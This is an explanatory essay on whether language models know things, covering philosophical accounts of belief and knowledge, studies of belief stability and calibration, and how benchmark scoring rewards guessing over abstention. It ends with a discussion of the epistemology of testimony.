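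Believing something about the world takes more than representing it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that nearly every theory explains belief and desire partly by dispositions to act. They think the case for internal representations is strong, but find the evidence on action inconclusive. They say the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough that pursuing goals is the best explanation of them. A model's behaviour in games suggests that it has plans, but does not settle the question.

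### Libraries and librarians

A library contains knowledge without knowing anything, unlike a librarian. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that language models are like libraries in this respect, which they call bibliotechnism. They associate it with the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology, like a printing press, for passing on and searching what people have written.

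One objection to bibliotechnism is that models constantly write meaningful sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism is compatible with this. They start with very simple programs that choose each word based on the few words before it. A new sentence from such a program can still get its meaning from the human text that supplied the pieces.

New names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Suppose a user describes an unusual beetle in her garden, and a model invents a name for it and uses the name throughout the conversation. No author has used that name for that beetle, so the model can't have copied the link between them. A defender of bibliotechnism could say that the name gets its reference from the user's description, or from people's general practice of naming things. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this complicates the theory and makes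 it less predictive than the simple alternative, that the model intended to name the beetle.

Their argument depends on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. They argue that anyone who gives this theory some credence should count new names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. This would not persuade Searle, who holds that behaviour can't show understanding.

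One advantage of interpretationism is that researchers can test it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single number from a model's outputs, treat it as the model's degree of belief, and use it to predict how the model will respond to new prompts. They find that this works for highly capable models, and that predictability generally rises with capability. For an interpretationist, this is about the best evidence available, and it favours the librarian. A thermostat is predictable too, as an opponent might object, but nobody needs to attribute a belief to it to predict it across many different questions.

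### Five definitions and a survey

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. In all of them, a model "believes" a statement when its confidence in that statement is high compared with the alternatives.

- On the *true belief* definition, the statement is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that implies it is false.
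- *Justified true belief* drops the demands about other statements but requires a rationale, such as sound reasoning or a source in the training data.
- If knowledge is *basic*, and nothing simpler defines it, the model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank".
- The *virtue* definition requires a true belief that the model holds purely because it is aiming at the truth.
- The *predictive* definition is a looser form of the true belief one. The model must probably be right about the statement and about the relevant things that follow from it.

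The "knowledge bank" poorly represents its source, Timothy Williamson's view. Williamson holds that knowledge is more basic than belief, but also that anyone who knows something believes it.

About half of the 105 survey respondents were philosophers, and 36% were computer scientists. They rated their agreement with each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

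| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Only 11% of the philosophers said that language models knew anything in 2024, and 54% said they did not. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. When asked whether a model could know something in theory, 24% of the philosophers said yes and 33% no, compared with 55% and 21% of the computer scientists. The groups were small and the answers were about 2024 models, so the figures are a poor guide to what the same people would say about today's models. Philosophers liked the virtue definition best, but it is the one nobody yet knows how to test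 in a model.

Fierro and colleagues show that a model can meet some of these definitions and fail others. They asked a small model, Llama-3-8B, about platypuses. It correctly answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs. The researchers conclude that it fails the true belief definition, because its answers imply that platypuses are not mammals. It meets the justified definition, since it could produce a step-by-step explanation of why platypuses count as mammals. It also meets the predictive definition, because a belief that mammals don't lay eggs is right nearly every time.

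The verdict of failure is too harsh. "Mammals don't lay eggs" is a generalisation like "birds fly", which people accept even though they know about penguins, and a zoologist might give all four of the model's answers. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. If people did, anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would already believe every theorem that follows from them. If people know almost nothing under a given definition of knowledge, a model's failure to meet that definition can't show that it lacks something people have.

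### Does a model stand by its answers?

A weaker demand is that a belief should hold reasonably steady. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Herrmann and Levinstein's argument that attributing a belief to a model requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and that one verbal report is not enough. It also cites Freedman and Toni's finding that models cannot report degrees of belief that satisfy the basic rules of probability. A model would break those rules if it gave 70% to a statement and 50% to its denial. People break them too, so this failure alone doesn't show that models have no beliefs.

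In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure steadiness directly. They start from the premise that two beliefs can be equally strong but not equally secure. A model may give the same support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also give some support to "Oslo is in Sweden". Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its belief about Paris.

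For a statement *P* that the model believes, let *X* be the set of other statements that it doesn't disbelieve, including those on which it takes no view. The stability of *P* is

γ(*P*) = (number of *x* in *X* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of statements in *X*),

where *t* is the lowest probability that any of the model's beliefs has. If *X* contains 200 statements and *P* stays above the threshold alongside 176 of them, its stability is 0.88. To estimate Pr(*P* | *x*), the researchers give the model a sentence of the form "Given *x*, *P*" and train a probe to read from its internal state whether it treats the sentence as true, false or neither.

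They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights, released between February 2024 and March 2025. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The strength of a belief accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. Different models tended to have the same unexpectedly fragile beliefs, which suggests the measure picks up more than noise.

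The researchers then checked whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs of similar strength but different stability, asked the model for a true-or-false judgment, and had a simulated user disagree three times. The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. However, the typical difference was only one to three percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in just 11 combinations. The combinations share statements and families of models, so they are not 36 independent tests. The effect is probably real but small.

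The stability scores depend on how the conditional probabilities are estimated. A second method pushed them all towards 1, so 0.71 should not be read as meaning that a model would abandon a medical belief alongside 29% of other statements. Stability is also not knowledge, or even a sign of it. Dies and colleagues point out that a false judgment that resisted all evidence would be perfectly stable.

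In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked whether models understand what believing is by testing how they handle the words "know" and "believe". The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. In one task, a user states a belief and asks whether he holds it. If he says he believes Lyon is the capital of France, the right answer is yes, he believes it, even though the belief is false. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

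Those models did know the facts, at least in the lightweight sense. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT* (2025), the most recent models in the study were over 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones. A score of 14.4% is far worse than guessing between yes and no, so DeepSeek R1 was most likely answering a different question, namely whether Lyon is the capital. That is a serious fault in a system that has to deal with people's mistakes, such as a patient's false belief about her medicine. But it is little evidence that the model has no position of its own, since it seems to have asserted its position when nobody asked for it.

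The gap was a little smaller in newer models. *Stanford Study Finds Leading AI Models Fail to Distinguish Belief From Fact* (Particle.news, 2025) gives the drop for false beliefs as 38.6% in models from before May 2024 and 34.3% overall. All of these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so their scores can't be assumed to describe current models.

### One answer, several verdicts

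A language model might answer "1603" to Kate's exam question, give the same date when the question is reworded in several ways, and use it to work out how long Elizabeth reigned. But the same model might apologise and agree if a user insists that the year was 1613. The accounts lead to different conclusions about the model and about Kate, although both gave the same correct answer.

| What knowing requires | Kate in the exam | The model |
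|---|---|---|
| Giving the right answer | Knows | Knows |
| A capacity to get it right | Knows | Knows |
| Information, use and reliable success in the context | Doubtful under time pressure | Knows, except perhaps when users insist |
| Dispositional belief, with a good link to the truth | Knows | Unclear |
| Conscious endorsement | Doesn't know | No agreed way to tell |
| Believing everything that follows | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
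| Being an agent with tasks of one's own | Can know | Doesn't know |

The model's apology might mean that it never had a settled view, or the model might have agreed only outwardly, as an employee might with a stubborn manager. Further tests could settle which. If the model goes on using 1603 in later calculations, or a probe finds that its internal state still favours 1603 after the apology, then it probably kept the belief and gave way only in words. If its calculations also switch to 1613, without any new evidence, it is hard to say that it believed either date. Goddu and colleagues would deny that the model knew the date whatever the tests showed, and even if it had refused to back down.

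## Knowing whether one knows

Kate wrote the right date for Elizabeth's death and thought she was guessing. She lost no marks, because an examiner gives a correct guess the same credit as a confident answer. But if a classmate had asked her for the date, she would have told him not to rely on her answer, and he would not have learned it. He would have done worse with a student who felt sure of every date she gave, including the wrong ones. That student may know more history than Kate, but nobody can use what she knows without accepting her mistakes too.

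### The model that knows less

Suppose two language models get the same 100 questions and may decline to answer any of them, which researchers call abstention. Model A answers 60 correctly and gives a false answer to 80% of the other 40. Model B answers 45 correctly but gives a false answer to 5% of the other 55.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 32 | 2.75 |
| Declined | 8 | 52.25 |
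| Right when it answers | 60 / 92 ≈ 65% | 45 / 47.75 ≈ 94% |

A scores much higher on accuracy, but B is safer to rely on, even though it contains less knowledge. Somebody who acts on A's answers will go wrong about one time in three, with no way to tell which time. With B, he will go wrong about one time in seventeen, and he will also have a list of 52 questions to look up elsewhere.

Whether B is also more useful depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0, and a false answer −λ, then A scores 60 − 32λ and B scores 45 − 2.75λ, so B scores higher when λ is more than about 0.51. A is the better choice in a pub quiz, where a wrong answer loses no points. B is the better choice when a false answer does at least a little over half as much harm as a right answer does good.

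A gives 15 more right answers than B, so its problem isn't a lack of knowledge. If A could also flag its 32 false answers, it would be better than B for every purpose.

### Calibration and sorting

A source can flag doubtful answers by attaching a confidence to each answer. The source is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it rains on 70% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

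Calibration is easy to achieve. A source that is right 60% of the time can give every answer 60% confidence and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to believe because it is the same for all of them. Suppose another source gives half its answers 90% confidence and the other half 30%, and is right that often in each half. It is also perfectly calibrated and right 60% of the time overall, but a user can accept the 90% answers and look up the rest.

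The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, tells these two sources apart. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)².

Lower scores are better, and a source that always says "50%" scores 0.25. A source can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. If its true chance of being right is *q* and it says *p*, its expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*.

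The table also gives AUROC, which measures only sorting. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. All four sources are right 60% of the time.

| What the source says | Calibrated? | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60%" every time | Yes | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| "90%" for one half (90% right), "30%" for the other (30% right) | Yes | 0.15 | 0.81 |
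| "100%" for one half (90% right), "60%" for the other (30% right) | No | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| "100%" when right, "0%" when wrong | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |

The third source is badly overconfident but still scores better than the first. Its Brier score is 0.24 + 0.05 − 0.09 = 0.20, where 0.24 is the score for always stating the average, 0.05 is the penalty for miscalibration, and 0.09 is the credit for separating its better answers from its worse ones. A user who knows this source's record can also read "100%" as 90% and "60%" as 30%, which makes it equivalent to the second source. Relabelling can't improve the first source in this way, because it doesn't separate its better answers from its worse ones.

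For abstention, sorting right answers from wrong ones matters more than calibration. A source that sorts well can decline to answer whenever its confidence is below some threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do and how much effort checking takes.

### What people feel they know

The psychologist Joseph Hart began the experimental study of this ability in 1965. He asked students general-knowledge questions and, whenever they couldn't answer, asked whether they felt they knew the answer. They then took a four-option test on the questions they had missed. In his first experiment, they picked the right option about three-quarters of the time when they had felt they knew the answer, and less than half the time when they hadn't. The feeling of knowing was therefore a useful guide to what they knew, but far from a perfect one. Even on questions they thought they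 didn't know, the students did better than the 25% expected from guessing, much as Kate did.

Many later experiments have found the same thing, but psychologists disagree about where the feeling comes from. In 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter gave people arithmetic problems and made them choose, in under a second, whether to recall the answer or work it out. After seeing certain numbers often, people tended to choose recall even for a new problem that combined those numbers with a different operation. The familiarity of the question was enough to make them feel they had an answer they could not have stored.

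Familiarity also misleads people about how well they understand things. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how objects such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters work. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of these objects and rated their understanding again. In the first study, with 16 graduate students, ratings fell by roughly a point after the students had tried to explain the devices and answer a test question about them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found a smaller drop for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and little or none for film plots and for procedures such as recipes. People can check whether they know a capital by trying to name it, but someone who can picture a toilet's handle and cistern may never notice that he can't explain how pressing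 the handle empties the cistern.

A well-known 2013 study reported that people who had to explain how a political policy would work became less sure they understood it and more moderate about it. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the study in 2021 with about a thousand people. Explaining a policy still lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but it did not make their political views more moderate.

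Access to other people's knowledge leads to a related mistake, which is overestimating one's own. In experiments that Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published in 2015, one group looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, and another group did not use the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects without outside help. The group that had searched rated themselves higher, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, even when their searches had found nothing useful. Because the question explicitly excluded outside help, they could not justify the higher ratings by counting the internet as part of their minds, even if Otto's notebook is part of his.

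Half a point on a rating scale is a small effect, and the ratings alone don't show that anyone would have failed to answer. Adrian Ward's eight experiments, published in 2021, give better evidence. People who had answered quiz questions with Google expected to do better on a later quiz without it than people who had relied on memory. Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh replicated the original effect in 2023.

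### A model's estimate of itself

Unlike people, language models assign a numerical probability to every token they might produce. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether these probabilities match how often a model is right, using models of 800 million to 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities matched their success rates well, and this match, called calibration, improved with size. Calibration depended heavily on the question format. Without visible options, a model divides its probability among several wordings of one answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Replacing one option with "none of the above" also made calibration much worse.

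For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer, then asked it for the probability that the answer was true, which they called P(True). P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and did better when the prompt included several of the model's other attempts. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". The training target for each question was the share of the model's own sampled answers that were right. Models trained only on trivia could partly predict which mathematics and programming problems they would get right, though their probabilities were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the researchers added a document containing the answer.

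P(IK) may not have much to do with self-knowledge. A model could predict its own successes well by learning which questions are hard for everybody. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The difference was small, so general difficulty may account for much of P(IK). This distinction doesn't matter to a user deciding which answers to believe.

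Preference-tuned models looked miscalibrated at first, but a single adjustment to the spread of their probabilities mostly fixed this. The original probabilities still carried information about how likely an answer was to be correct, but the numbers were off, as with the source that says "100%" and means 90%.

### Why grading rewards guessing

If models have usable estimates of their own reliability, it is odd that they so often state falsehoods without hedging. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a leading open model of the time for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn.

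Their explanation has two parts, and the first concerns pretraining. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only by seeing it. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed: the share of observations that occurred exactly once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that her next sighting will be of a new species. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Their theorem says that, with probability of at least 99%,

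error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of the *N* training examples that appear once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays *E* is 364. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms come to only about 0.02.

The bound is not an argument against calibration, even though its last term lets a model with a large δ escape it. Calibration here concerns the probabilities a model assigns to whole answers, which readers don't see. A model that assigns the same probability to each of 365 dates is perfectly calibrated about a birthday that wasn't in its training data, but when it has to answer, it outputs one date as a fact. The falsehood comes from stating a guess without its probability, and a model that answered "I don't know" would avoid it. A database with a calculator attached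 never hallucinates if it outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

The second part of the explanation is about why later training often hasn't taught models to abstain, as it ought to. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives some, but may still rank it below a reasonable-looking answer that contains falsehoods. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know".

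OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives a real pair of this kind, tested on short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right when it answers | 46% | 24% |

The older o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly but gave nearly three times as many false answers. Neither of these 2025 models was a good source on such questions, but the newer one, unlike o4-mini, often declined to answer.

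Kalai and colleagues propose to fix this by telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, answering has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Abstaining scores 0, so the best policy is to answer above the threshold and abstain below it. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3. The idea is familiar from examinations. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point makes a blind guess worth nothing on average, which is the formula's result for *t* = 20%.

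Models A and B would fare as follows, if neither changed its behaviour in response to the rule.

| Answer only if more than … sure | Penalty for a mistake | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| 50% | 1 | 28 | 42 |
| 75% | 3 | −36 | 37 |
| 90% | 9 | −228 | 20 |

An ideal model would answer freely in the first row and cautiously in the last, which "Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls behavioural calibration. Researchers could check for it by raising the threshold and seeing whether the model's answers become fewer and more accurate. This avoids asking the model to state its confidence as a number, which can lead to remarks such as "I'm 1/365 certain". The paper also recommends including the penalties in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test won't change much if nine other tests still reward guessing.

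The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks keep models guessing. The paper doesn't compare a model trained under the old scoring with one trained under the new. The explanation is still plausible, especially since reinforcement learning with an exact-match check builds the same incentive directly into training. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because the model still does better by guessing whenever the search fails.

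### Asking for a second look

A penalty for false answers can help only if the model can to some extent tell which of its answers are false. One obvious way to test this is to ask the model whether its answers are correct. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself* (Phalod, May 2026) did this with five small open models of 1.1 to 8 billion weights. Each model chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and then judged whether its choice was correct. The probability it assigned to "True" was used as its confidence.

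The results depended heavily on the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the self-check raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.89. Among the half of its answers in which the model was most confident, 12% were wrong with the self-check and 36% without it. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions, the AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.67. For the smallest model, TinyLlama, it fell from 0.56 to 0.36, which is worse than chance and means the self-check tended to give more confidence to wrong answers than to right ones.

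A natural explanation is that a model can catch a slip in reasoning by rechecking its answer, but not a misconception, because it still has the same misconception when it checks. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. Another model about the size of Qwen-7B did badly on both.

The gains also look larger than they are, because the self-check was mainly compared with a weak signal, the average log-probability of the tokens in each option. On the science questions, that average sorted Qwen-7B's answers barely better than chance. The sum of the log-probabilities did much better and needed no second question. Among the half of Qwen-7B's answers ranked most confident, 15% would have been wrong using the sum, against 12% using the self-check. On TruthfulQA, the sum clearly beat the self-check, with an AUROC of 0.74. In some cases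 the self-check sorted answers better but made calibration worse.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues gave two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, the same 100 trivia questions, later dropping one with a disputed answer. Each model stated a confidence along with its answer, then judged the answer in a second step. It then answered the question three more times so that the researchers could see how consistent its answers were.

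| Signal | DeepSeek AUROC | DeepSeek Brier | Sonnet AUROC | Sonnet Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| Second judgment, P(True) | 0.920 | 0.132 | 0.959 | 0.061 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.765 | 0.057 | 0.790 | 0.148 |

Stated confidence sorted the answers very well. DeepSeek was right 90.9% of the time, so always saying "90.9%" would have given a Brier score of 0.083, about twice its actual score. Its second judgment also sorted the answers very well, with an AUROC of 0.920, but it was poorly calibrated. Its average confidence was only 78%, which made its Brier score worse than that of the constant answer. Someone who took these numbers at face value would look up many answers that were right, though anyone who knew the model was underconfident could correct for it.

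Repeating the question was the least useful method for separating right answers from wrong ones. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, the model gave the same wrong answer all three extra times. Repetition can expose a random error, but a model that has stored the wrong boxer's name will keep giving it.

Wording also affected the confidence scores. When the researchers rephrased the request for confidence in the same answers, or asked for the chance of being wrong and subtracted it from one, the scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. This alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold, so a user with that cut-off would have trusted those answers under one wording and not under another.

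These figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors, and a single mistake in the answer key can matter. Meyer and colleagues found several such mistakes. For example, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, so automatic grading had marked the correct answer, eight, as wrong. Correcting these mistakes raised measured accuracy by several points and made both models appear better calibrated, because a confident right answer looks like overconfidence when it is marked wrong.

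The researchers also had DeepSeek write 100 short biographical claims and state its confidence in each. Wikipedia supported 83 of the claims, contradicted five, and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. Five contradicted claims are too few for a firm conclusion, but someone reading one of those biographies would probably not have taken 83% confidence as a warning.

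### Current scores and their denominators

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that deducts points for false answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The questions have short answers that only an expert would be likely to know, and models must answer without search or other tools. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as wrong.

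If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* declined, the test reports three figures:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*);
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*);
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the rate differs from both the share of all questions answered falsely and the share of the model's answers that are false.

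At the test's launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% put its score well below zero.

Models have improved a great deal since then. GPT-5.5 later raised the top accuracy on the original questions to 57%, Artificial Analysis reported. In October 2026 the firm launched version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the old ones. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Two versions of Gemini 4 share the lowest hallucination rate,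 4%.

Fable's two figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions falsely. These false answers make up about 13% of the answers that were simply right or wrong (12 out of 91). Its hallucination rate is much higher, at about 57%, because it counts false answers as a share of only the 21% of questions Fable didn't get right. Reading that rate as the share of Fable's answers that are false would overstate the share more than fourfold.

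The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it would previously have declined. It would give no more false answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). Artificial Analysis includes both measures in its general index of model ability, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. The change would therefore add 0.10 points to Fable's index for accuracy and subtract about 0.14 for hallucination, lowering the index by about 0.04 points overall.

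A low hallucination rate means little without the accuracy beside it. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on version 1.1 with a rate of 8%. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis at one point ranked another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with 1%. The easiest way for a small model to get such a low rate is to decline almost every question, and a model that declined them all would score a perfect 0%. The net score is harder to game this way, because a model that always declines gets a 0, which is now far behind the leaders.

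The net score depends partly on how a model interprets "confident", a problem the explicit thresholds would fix. In the original test, models were told to answer only if confident, and that declining was better than being wrong, but not how confident they had to be. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% will therefore score lower than one with a threshold nearer 50%, even if both distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones equally well.

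## Relying on someone's word, and on a machine's

A botanist can find out how old a felled oak is by counting the rings on its stump or asking the forester. Either may give her the right answer, but only the forester can work out why she is asking and mention that lightning damaged the tree when it was young. The philosopher Edward Craig calls the forester an informant and the stump a source of information, and he connects the concept of knowledge only to informants.

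### Good informants

Most theories of knowledge look for conditions that fit clear cases of it, but Craig starts by asking what people use the concept for. As MacBain (2004) explains in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, Craig's answer is that people need true beliefs to act on and can get only some of them through their own eyes and ears, so they need a way to pick out others who are worth asking. A good informant has a true belief about the answer, and also has some property that an inquirer can detect and that correlates with being right. Someone who wants to know if it is raining can ask the colleague by the window, because anyone can see where she is sitting and people who sit there are usually right about rain. An informant also cooperates, in that she understands what the inquirer is trying to do and can tell him what he needs even if he asked for something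 slightly different.

So far this describes someone useful to one inquirer at one moment. People also recommend informants to each other, so Craig thinks they gradually drop any requirement that depends on a particular inquirer's situation. The colleague by the window still counts as a good informant if the inquirer can't see her, as long as somebody else could point her out. The standard also rises, because the person who recommends her doesn't know how much others will risk by relying on her answer. Craig thinks the ordinary concept of someone who knows developed this way.

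Craig's account explains why knowing seems to require belief. An examiner who had noticed that Kate's guesses about Tudor dates are nearly always right could learn the year from her answer, much as the botanist learns a tree's age from its rings. But Kate would tell a classmate to look it up. Craig holds that someone who lacks the belief is at most a potential source of information, and so does not know, though most of the passers-by who heard Kate's story disagreed.

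Richard Feldman objects that someone who never tells anybody anything can still know a great deal. MacBain replies that such a person should share what she knows, and that all that is missing is communication. That reply fails for a doctor who keeps a patient's diagnosis secret, since she knows the diagnosis and is right to say nothing. Craig has a better defence. He set out to explain why people have the concept of knowledge, not to define it strictly, so one awkward case doesn't refute him. But his account also can't easily settle disputed cases, such as language models.

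Jonathan Dancy's objection is more useful here. People who are ill want a healer they can recognise as one, but a doctor doesn't have to be recognisable to be a doctor. Dancy suggests that recognisability likewise matters when searching for a knower but isn't part of knowing. Feldman adds that Craig's high standard is unhelpful in small matters, since somebody who wants a decent cup of coffee will happily ask a person who is only fairly likely to be right. Both objections concern the theory of knowledge and don't affect Craig's practical point that a person who needs an answer has to find someone who is right often enough for the purpose, shows some sign of it, and will tell him the truth.

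### Believing a stranger

Philosophers disagree about how much evidence a hearer needs before he may believe a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the dispute to David Hume and Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century. Reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't rest on what others have told him. Non-reductionists, who follow Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what he is told unless he has a reason to doubt it (a "defeater").

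The most sweeping form of reductionism requires evidence that people in general tend to speak the truth. C. A. J. Coady objects that hardly anyone has such evidence. A person who has confirmed a few reports about the weather and the neighbours has confirmed almost nothing in history or medicine, and if she uses Bill's word to confirm Alice's, she then needs somebody to confirm Bill's. Elizabeth Fricker requires only that the hearer have reasons to believe the particular speaker on that subject and occasion. For example, a man whose friend says she has bought a puppy may have reason to believe her because he has known her for years and met her last two puppies.

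Even that requirement may be too strong. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without testing them first, which is why Fricker makes an exception for young children. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to his hotel knows almost nothing about her, yet he seems justified in following her directions. A reductionist can answer that the setting gives him reason to trust her, since people seldom have a motive to misdirect a tourist.

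Reid thought people have a natural tendency to tell the truth, a matching tendency to believe what they hear, and some sense of when not to. Coady and Tyler Burge have defended modern versions of his view. Critics complain that it permits gullibility, because it lets a reader believe an anonymous blogger whom the reader may have no particular reason to doubt. Jennifer Lackey developed the complaint with the example of Sam, who sees an alien drop what looks like a diary in English. According to the diary, tigers have eaten some of the alien's companions. Sam has no evidence against this, but Lackey thinks it would be irrational of him to believe it, because for all he knows, aliens write diaries as fiction or use "not" to affirm things.

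Perrine's *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* answers Lackey by arguing that Sam does have a reason to doubt the alien's diary. Like most adults, Sam knows many ways in which testimony can go wrong. He can dismiss most of them from experience when the speaker is human, but he has no such experience with aliens. Perrine sees no reason why Sam couldn't have learned from the same diary if he had found it without seeing who dropped it.

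Perrine's reply brings the two sides close to agreement, at least about adults facing an unfamiliar kind of speaker. People who first used a chatbot in 2022 were in something like Sam's position. The machine wrote fluent English, and they knew how human testimony goes wrong but not how the machine's did. Few people would answer a casual question with an invented reference, complete with page numbers, but early chatbots regularly did. A follower of Fricker would say those users needed evidence that the machine was reliable. A follower of Reid could say the machine's strangeness was itself a reason for doubt that only evidence could remove.

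### A teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Many philosophers have held that testimony can pass knowledge on but never create it. In their view, people can't learn a fact from the word of a speaker who doesn't know it, just as they can't remember a fact they never knew. If these philosophers are right, whether a language model knows anything matters a great deal to its users.

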